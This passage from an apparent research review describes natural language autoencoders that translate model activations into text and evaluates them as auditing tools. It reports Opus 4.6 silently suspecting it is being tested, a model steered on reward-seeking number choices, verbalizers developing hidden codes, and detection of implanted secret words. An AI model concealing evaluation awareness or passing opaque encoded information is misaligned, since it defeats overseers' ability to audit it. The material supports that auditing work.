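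The researchers raise a similar doubt about whether NLAs can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, explanations suggested this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of these 10 the model never mentioned it. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but the same pattern would appear if the model represented only how artificial a prompt looks, without believing it was being tested.

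The editing experiments are the best reply to the argument, because they change the model's behaviour. In one, the user asked for an odd number while the model's instructions said even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, and it then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the representation influences the choice, but not that it must be a belief, since it might only encode the instructions. They recommend testing a sample of claims about the model's reasoning in this way and marking untested claims as hypotheses.

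Denamganaï tested the argument with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, giving the reconstructor two explanations and checking which one produced a representation closer to the real one. The verbalizer's own explanation did better in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other representations. It did better in only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim changed, such as *trademark* to *copyright*. This second result comes from 35 conversations and is not clearly different from chance.

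The reconstructor was more sensitive to a description's wording than to its truth. Changing one claim moved the rebuilt representation further from the real one by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it by 1.78 degrees.

A weakness of the test is that it assumes the verbalizer's original explanation is true. In the warm-start experiment, only 7.6 percent of the claims made by a normally trained NLA for the same model were plausible. If many of the original claims were false, the changed copies would often replace one false claim with another. Even a reconstructor that responded to truth would then do little better than chance. The finding about wording doesn't depend on this assumption.

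### Linear probes on the same representations

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed much the same method and compared it with linear probes on Qwen3-8B. For each task, a language model read the explanation of a text's last token and answered a yes-or-no question about the text, while the probe used the representation directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

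| Property | Linear probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probe did better than the explanations on every task. The explanations did no better than chance at identifying languages, because the training text was in English. A version also trained on text in other languages reached 78.5 percent on that task.

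Each probe needed labels for its property, while the explanations needed none, so the loss of accuracy may be acceptable for tense and sports news. The loss was much greater in arithmetic. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit of the answer from the representation every time, but the verbalizer's explanations contained that digit only 52 percent of the time and never gave the full answer.

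The explanations scored higher on another measure. When a representation was turned into text and then reconstructed, the original was the closest match among 1,000 representations 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev concludes that this mostly shows that representations can be recovered from the text, not that the text describes them well. A verbalizer can score well by guessing the surrounding text, because the reconstructor is a version of the studied model and will process that text in much the same way.

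### Making the content easier to read

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) examined 1,517 specific claims by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of them. The share of claims grounded in the representation is probably higher, because the test often missed content known to be there. Probes recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic, which suggests that many of these facts were missing from the representations. This may be partly why the verbalizer produces unsupported details.

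In small artificial experiments where the right answers were known, Dingeto found hidden codes. All five runs of standard training produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A second reconstructor, trained separately, mostly didn't rely on it, so the wording's meaning was specific to the pair trained together. This shows that standard training can produce such codes, but it doesn't contradict the paraphrasing tests on large models, which were run on different NLAs.

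Dingeto's remedy is to train the studied model so that chosen content stays easy to read from its representations. During training, linear classifiers use those representations to predict which words from a list occurred recently, and the model is rewarded when they succeed. With this training, 44 percent of the words that a new verbalizer named for Pythia-160M had occurred in the text, compared with 6 percent without it. A separate probe also distinguished true claims from false ones better, with an AUROC of 0.965 compared with 0.823.

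The method needed no annotators, since a program can check which words a text contains. But researchers must choose the list of words in advance, and the probe showed no advantage on words outside it. They must also train the model they are studying, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

### Reusing a verbalizer on altered models

Training a new NLA for every altered version of a model would be expensive, so several researchers have tested whether an existing one still works. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word. The explanations stated the word at 14 to 27 percent of the tokens. However, if the text contained hints, a verbalizer could have recovered them and inferred the word.

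Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's representation from the altered model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer, which named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the text is only standard formatting and a general instruction to be helpful. That text contains no hints, so the word must have come from the change in the model.

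They also tested whether arithmetic on representations carries over to the explanations. For example, subtracting the representation of *man* from that of *king* and adding that of *woman* should produce an explanation that mentions *queen*. At the word's own token, 80 to 87 percent of explanations named the expected word. This suggests that a verbalizer responds systematically to the content of a representation, at least for single words. The NLAs were better at identifying harmful behaviours that a model had learned through further training than a method without access to the representations, but worse than the best specialised methods.

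### Supervision returns

In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed both the input and the training in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their verbalizer for Qwen3-8B receives representations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of the earlier tokens' representations. These changes improved results on most of their tests. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to guess the period in which a book was written, a blogger's age group or a writer's native language. Even with an ordinary NLA, it usually guessed better from explanations of a few tokens than from the text itself.

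Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 steps, the scores for the historical period and for methods of solving maths problems fell, while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

Training is also slow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent 1.5 days on 16 high-end chips on the reinforcement learning of one NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model. Producing explanations is slow too, and explaining every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried explaining the average representation of a stretch of text instead. With longer stretches, the verbalizer identified the secret word in Taboo less often, because that information is concentrated at one token. But it more often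 detected that the model was making up a fact, as long as the stretch didn't extend beyond the invented passage.

To reduce false claims, the researchers added 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and its likely continuations, and rewarded accurate claims. This substantially improved accuracy. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, however, the verbalizer learned to give vague explanations. For a notice about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named two other universities, while the one rewarded throughout training mentioned only an academic event, "likely university setting".

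The supervision has the same limit as the training questions for activation oracles, because Claude can judge only what it can check. Its instructions are to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state.
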